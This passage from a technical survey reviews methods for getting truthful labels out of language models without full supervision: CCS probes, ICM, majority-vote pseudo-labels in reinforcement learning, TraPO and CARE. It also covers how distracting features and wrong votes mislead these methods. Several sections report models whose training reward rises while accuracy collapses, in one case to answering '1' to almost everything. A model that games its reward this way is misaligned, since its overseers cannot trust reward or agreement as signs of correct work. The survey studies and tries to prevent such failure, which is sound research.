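The guarantee doesn't cover ICM as Wen and colleagues used it, because N was zero. Qiu and colleagues conjecture, with a heuristic argument, that the pretraining data acts as the labelled examples, and that searching for coherence alone is then equivalent to the method with labels when the number of unlabelled questions is right. Their experiments also give reason for caution. A small Llama model solved 25% of school maths problems at the start. Accuracy averaged 46% in the best round of each run, which can't be identified without knowing the answers, but had fallen to 36% by the fortieth and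 last round.

### Which side is true

In ICM the words "true" and "false" have a meaning for the model. The method that Burns and colleagues used to search a model's internal activity, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), doesn't use them that way, and so it can't tell which side is which. It trains a small program called a *probe* to turn the activity for each question into two probabilities, p for the answer "yes" and q for "no". The probe tries to minimize

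(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would add 0.25 to the loss for each question. Swapping p and q changes neither term, so reversing every answer leaves the loss unchanged.

Burns and colleagues found that CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS was attractive mainly because it could work when a model's answers were unreliable. When they filled the prompt with wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%.

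A few labels can settle which side of the probe is true. If one side is right on 70% of questions, a single randomly chosen label agrees with that side 70% of the time. The majority of 11 labels agrees with it 92% of the time, and the majority of 21 labels 97% of the time.

But labels can't fix a probe that tracks something other than truth. Farquhar and colleagues told a model that a character called Alice was an expert on film reviews, and added a randomly chosen opinion from her to each review. The probes found by CCS and similar methods then mostly tracked Alice's opinion. Such a probe agrees with about half of the correct labels whichever way round we read it, so using labels to choose its direction doesn't help. The labels can reveal the failure, but fixing it requires a different probe. Out of 100 labels, a probe that tracks Alice's opinion would match about 50, while one that was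 right 70% of the time would match about 70.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the examples into groups and adjusts each group separately, which should remove distracting features. Canavan and colleagues tested this method on maths problems with a distracting opinion added and found that it made no appreciable difference.

### When truth isn't the most obvious feature

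Wen and colleagues introduced mutual predictability partly to avoid the weakness Farquhar's team found. But labels that follow Alice's opinion can also predict one another very well. Canavan and colleagues therefore tested a wider range of methods on harder data. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it gives similarly accurate labels with much less compute. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about ICM.

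In one test, the models had to choose the correct solution from two attempts at a maths problem. The team altered the prompt or one of the solutions, chosen at random, and measured how far accuracy fell.

| Distraction | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's opinion favours one solution | A loss of more than 10 points for most methods |
| One solution has extra punctuation | Within 5 points of the original for most methods |
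| One solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points of the original for most methods |

Canavan and colleagues think the professor's opinion did the most damage because it stood out most to the model. That makes it hard to predict which data will cause trouble, since people may not know what stands out to a model.

Naturally occurring features also caused problems. The team used political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method produced labels that matched leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether the statements were factually correct, almost every method still sorted them by political leaning. When the prompt asked which online comments were sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual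 explicitness.

One possible remedy is *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which people label questions they can check, and developers train the model or a probe on those labels, hoping it will also work on questions people can't check. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements that one number is larger than another. They also tried combining these labels with CCS, and used them to weight the probes in a large group. The labels should favour truth over political leaning, because politics doesn't help to compare numbers.

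Groups of probes built from the main patterns in the model's activity avoided the political distraction but failed on the comments. Using several kinds of easy questions instead of one made little difference in an early test. A label on an easy question helps determine the label on a hard one only if the same internal pattern marks truth in both, which has not been verified.

Unbalanced data was another problem. Someone looking for malicious computer commands may have thousands of safe examples and no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of ten commands, scoring each method by how often it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one, where 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, every method trained on them scored 0.75 or less. The probe trained on comparing numbers scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama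 model. With the 8-billion-parameter model it scored only 0.67, below the 0.75 that CCS reached with that model on balanced data.

Results on maths problems were less consistent. Training only on correct solutions made CCS clearly worse, as the team expected, but training only on incorrect ones left it as good as before or better. So an imbalance isn't always harmful, but without labels nobody would know how unbalanced the data was.

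Some questions have no correct answer, and a good method should be uncertain about them. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested this by mixing maths solutions with political claims about what people ought to do, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Every method without labels for this task, including the one trained on easy questions, was about as confident about the political claims as about the maths, or more so. Some methods had only learned to tell maths from politics. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe trained on labelled examples of both kinds, with the political claims marked halfway between true and false, did much better.

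## Training on a few verified answers and many unverified ones

Coherence-based methods such as ICM choose a set of labels and then train a model on them. In reinforcement learning, a model can produce new labels at every step, so early mistakes can cause later ones, as they did in NELL. Several teams have tested whether a few verified answers can prevent this.

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* is a standard way to train models to reason about mathematics and code. The model attempts each question several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The usual method, GRPO, calculates each attempt's *advantage* by subtracting the mean reward for the question from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard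 deviation.

This requires a correct answer to every question, which is expensive in fields such as medicine. A label-free version instead uses the answer the model gives most often. This majority answer is a pseudo-label, like the beliefs NELL trained on.

### One question, eight attempts

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15. In eight attempts, a model answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 20 once.

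| Answer | Attempts | Advantage using the majority answer | Advantage using the verified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 20 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The majority vote rewards the five wrong attempts that agree and penalises both correct ones. The model becomes more likely to answer 12, so the wrong majority will probably be larger next time. If the model eventually answers 12 in all eight attempts, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. The question then no longer affects training, and only what the model learns from other questions can change its answer.

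### Growing agreement, falling accuracy

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three open Qwen3 models on majority answers to mathematics questions. Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The share of majority answers that were correct had been declining steadily before the fall. Training stayed stable when the team excluded every question with a wrong majority answer, so those wrong answers were the main cause of the fall. Finding them required the correct answer to every question, so the experiment identifies the cause without providing a remedy.

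In an extreme case from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model came to answer "1" to almost every question. Its average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose answer was 1. One remedy, which needs no labels, was to use the rewards to directly train only the reasoning before the final answer. Accuracy then stayed close to that of a model trained on correct answers.

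*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose majority answers to hard competition problems were nearly all wrong from the start. Its attempts eventually agreed almost completely, and its accuracy fell to zero.

The reward and the level of agreement both go up during these failures, so anyone watching only those measures would miss them. Testing on a few verified questions kept out of training would reveal them. On 50 such questions, a fall from 44.0% to 2.4% would mean going from about 22 correct answers to about one.

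### Choosing questions by their learning curves

Verified answers can also guide the training itself. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, used them to decide which majority answers to trust. Their method, TraPO, records a *pass rate* for each question every time the model goes through the training set. This is the share of attempts that match the verified answer, or the majority answer if the question has no verified one.

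TraPO first trains the model only on the verified questions for several rounds. It then compares how each unverified question's pass rate changes over time with the average for the verified questions. It trains the model on the tenth of unverified questions whose pass-rate curves are most similar to that average, plus any others above a fixed similarity threshold. It adds the chosen questions' curves to the average used for later comparisons.

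The measure of similarity is the cosine, which depends on the shape of a curve and not its overall height. Suppose the verified questions average 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% over four rounds. An unverified question with 30%, 40%, 60% and 70% scores 0.99, and one that stays at 90% throughout scores 0.91. Even one that falls from 80% to 20% in equal steps scores 0.67, above the threshold of 0.5 that the team used in some tests, so the measure is rather loose. It also can't distinguish a model that gradually settles on a wrong answer from one that gradually learns the right answer, because both produce the same rising curve.

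In practice the curves were still informative. When Yang and colleagues calculated them from the correct answers, the model did over 40% better on the most similar tenth of unverified questions than on the least similar tenth. The relationship remained strong when they calculated the curves from agreement instead.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and averaged its accuracy over six sets of test problems. Before this training it scored 19.0%.

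| Method | Verified questions | Unverified questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0 | 45,000 | 38.2% |
| Best label-free method | 0 | 45,000 | 38.3% |
| Verified answers only | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4% |
| Verified answers plus majority vote | 1,000 | 3,000 | 39.2% |
| Verified answers plus an entropy reward | 1,000 | 3,000 | 40.0% |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% |
| Verified answers only | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1% |
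| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6% |
| Verified answers only | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5% |

The entropy reward favours attempts in which the model is confident of each word. Using it to train on 3,000 unverified questions alongside the 1,000 verified ones raised the score by only 0.6 points, and adding majority votes lowered it by 0.2. TraPO gained 3.2 points from the same 3,000 questions by selecting which ones to train on.

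That gain depends on the settings. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, or only two rounds of initial training, accuracy was between 39% and 40%, about the same as with the verified answers alone. Finding good settings and choosing the best version of each model during training both require more verified answers. The team used a separate validation set to choose the best version for every method, which probably also reduced the effect of late collapse on the label-free methods' scores.

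TraPO with 4,000 verified answers performed about as well as full supervision with 45,000, a large reduction in the number of verified answers needed. It scored 0.1 points higher on average, but three repeats of the smaller experiment varied by about 0.4 points, so the two are effectively tied. Yang and colleagues state that TraPO wins on every benchmark, but their results show it behind on two of the six mathematics tests and level on a third. The comparison may also favour TraPO, because they note that many passes through a small set can work better than fewer passes through a large one. Training on the 4,000 verified answers alone came within 2.4 points of full supervision.

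The verified answers don't have to cover the same subject as the unverified ones. With 1,000 verified mathematics questions and 1,000 unverified questions from other subjects, TraPO scored 56.9% on three tests outside mathematics. The best label-free method scored 53.4%, and training with all 2,000 answers verified gave 57.8%.

### Which answers to verify

Yang and colleagues chose their verified questions at random. Wang and colleagues asked which questions are most worth verifying during training. They measured the value of a correct label by how much it would change the advantages. For a question with G attempts, they list the advantages twice, as A using the verified answer and as Ã using the majority answer, and calculate

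d = √((A₁ − Ã₁)² + … + (A_G − Ã_G)²).

They call this distance the *corrective advantage gap*. It is zero if the majority answer is right, since the label then changes nothing. If five of eight attempts agree on a wrong answer, the gap depends on how many of the other three are right.

| Correct attempts | Corrective advantage gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4.88 |
| 2 | 5.28 |
| 3 | 5.66 |

A verified answer helps most when some of the model's attempts are right but its most common answer is wrong. If no attempt is right, the verified answer sets every advantage to zero. This has the same effect as discarding the question, which doesn't require a verified answer.

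The gap also limits how similar the two labels' effects on the model can be. In the simplest case, the cosine between the two changes to the model is 1 − d²/2G. For the question with two correct attempts, the cosine is about −0.75, so training on the majority answer moves the model mostly in the wrong direction.

The gap can't be calculated until someone has verified the answer, so Wang and colleagues predict it. Their method, CARE, uses two small classifiers that take as input the distribution of answers, the length of the attempts, and the model's internal activity. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the most reliable 10% to 25% of majority answers, giving less weight to the less certain ones. The second predicts the gap for the remaining questions, and people verify those with the largest predicted gaps, up to 20% of all questions. CARE discards the rest,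 more than half of the questions. It also uses the verified answers to train the classifiers.

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% verified at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% verified by actual gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
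| 20% verified using CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All verified | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Verifying a random 20% of the questions barely helped, and training still collapsed, because the other 80% still used majority answers. Models did better when trained only on the verified 20%. The method in the third row uses the correct answers to find the largest gaps, which nobody could do in practice, yet it scores below CARE because it keeps every remaining majority answer. Much of CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding doubtful questions. A badly placed clue in Sudoku is only wasted, but here the unverified questions around a badly placed label can do harm.

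The difference was larger on logic puzzles. With the 4-billion-parameter model, majority voting scored 26.3%, random verification 29.6%, CARE 85.3% and full verification 90.2%.

People may have had to verify up to 40% of the distinct questions, more than the budget suggests, because the model went through the questions twice and CARE made a new selection from each batch. The smallest model needed a budget of 40% to match full verification.

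### When wrong votes cancel out

Label-free training can work even when some majority answers are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that many wrong votes do little damage because each training step combines the effects of hundreds of questions. A question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so the other questions can outweigh a wrong label.

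The effect of wrong labels on training depends on how their errors add up. Suppose each of 256 questions pushes the model one unit in a shared, useful direction, and wrong labels add an error of five units to each push. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to 1,280 units, compared with 256 units of useful change. If they point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and add up to about 5 × √256, or 80 units. Singer's method for finding camera orientations relies on the same kind of cancellation.

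Wilson and colleagues compared how training on majority answers and training on correct answers changed five models. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two changes had the same direction (a cosine of 1, within the margin of error). Randomly reversing 20% of the correct rewards made the change smaller but kept its direction. When they reversed the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct attempts wrong and the shortest incorrect attempts right, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so training pushed the model slightly in the wrong direction.

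Training also helped on questions where the majority vote was wrong. In the first training batch for a 4-billion-parameter model, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and the combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The team also tracked 66 hard test problems that the model's majority vote initially got wrong. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, the majority was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation would explain.

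Training on correct answers still gave better results. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer from 64 attempts was right on 77.2% of a standard set of 500 problems, up from 74.7%. With training on correct answers, it was right on 84.5%. The errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

Wrong votes are tolerable when each batch contains many varied questions and the mistakes are specific to individual questions. The votes should also come from the current model. Labels from a frozen copy of the original model were almost as accurate, but produced only 63% of the useful change, compared with 98% for current votes. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, or when a model is trained repeatedly on the same questions until its errors build up.

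This is compatible with the collapse Wang and colleagues saw. Wilson and colleagues ran 26 training steps, whereas two passes through Wang's 17,398 questions in batches of 64 take about 540. A likely explanation is that errors start out unrelated and become shared as training continues. A model that answers "1" to everything makes the same mistake on nearly every question, so its errors no longer cancel out.

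### Mistakes in the verified answers

A wrong verified answer does harm only if some attempts match it. In the question with eight attempts, suppose the answer key lists 51 instead of 15. No attempt matches, so every advantage is zero and the question drops out of training. In TraPO, a pass rate that is always zero also leaves the shape of the average curve unchanged. But if the key lists 12, the wrong answer most attempts gave, it has the same effect as the wrong majority vote. A typing error is therefore much less dangerous than a misconception shared by the model and the person checking.

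Neither case triggers a warning. A follow-up system, *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compares existing labels with the answers the model gives consistently over time and proposes corrections. This could catch the typing error once the model had learned to answer 15, but it would not correct the shared misconception. It could also replace a correct label if the model were consistently wrong.

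### Small models and short answers

The models in these experiments have at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems, and most belong to the Qwen family. TraPO helped a Llama model less, raising its score from 17.1% to 20.7%, compared with 19.5% for majority voting. Yang and colleagues found that when training on the verified answers barely improves the model, those answers are a poor guide to choosing other questions.

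Some of the gains may also come from memory. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, and that models may have seen test questions in their earlier training. If so, training could be helping the model recall those answers, which would make a few labels seem more effective than they would be on new questions. One of TraPO's tests, the AIME 2025 competition, took place after the release of the model it used. On that test, TraPO with 1,000 verified answers scored 13.8%, compared with 13.5% for training on the verified answers alone and 12.7% for majority voting. The test has only 30 problems, too few to show whether memory explains the gains, but TraPO's advantage on it is much smaller than its overall average advantage.

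Majority voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers, and two good essays almost never have the same wording. Even short answers can be a problem when only two are possible. In mathematics, wrong attempts can scatter over many numbers while correct ones coincide, so the right answer can win with two votes out of eight. On a true-or-false question, all the wrong attempts agree, so the right answer needs more than half the votes.

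Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026), in *DECOMPOSERL*, tried the approach on this kind of question, judging whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. They verified 10% of the claims and used the majority verdict for the rest, and report that their system still outperformed the methods they compared it with. However, part of the reward didn't depend on the majority verdict being right, because it scored the questions the model asked while checking the claim, for example on whether the evidence could answer them.
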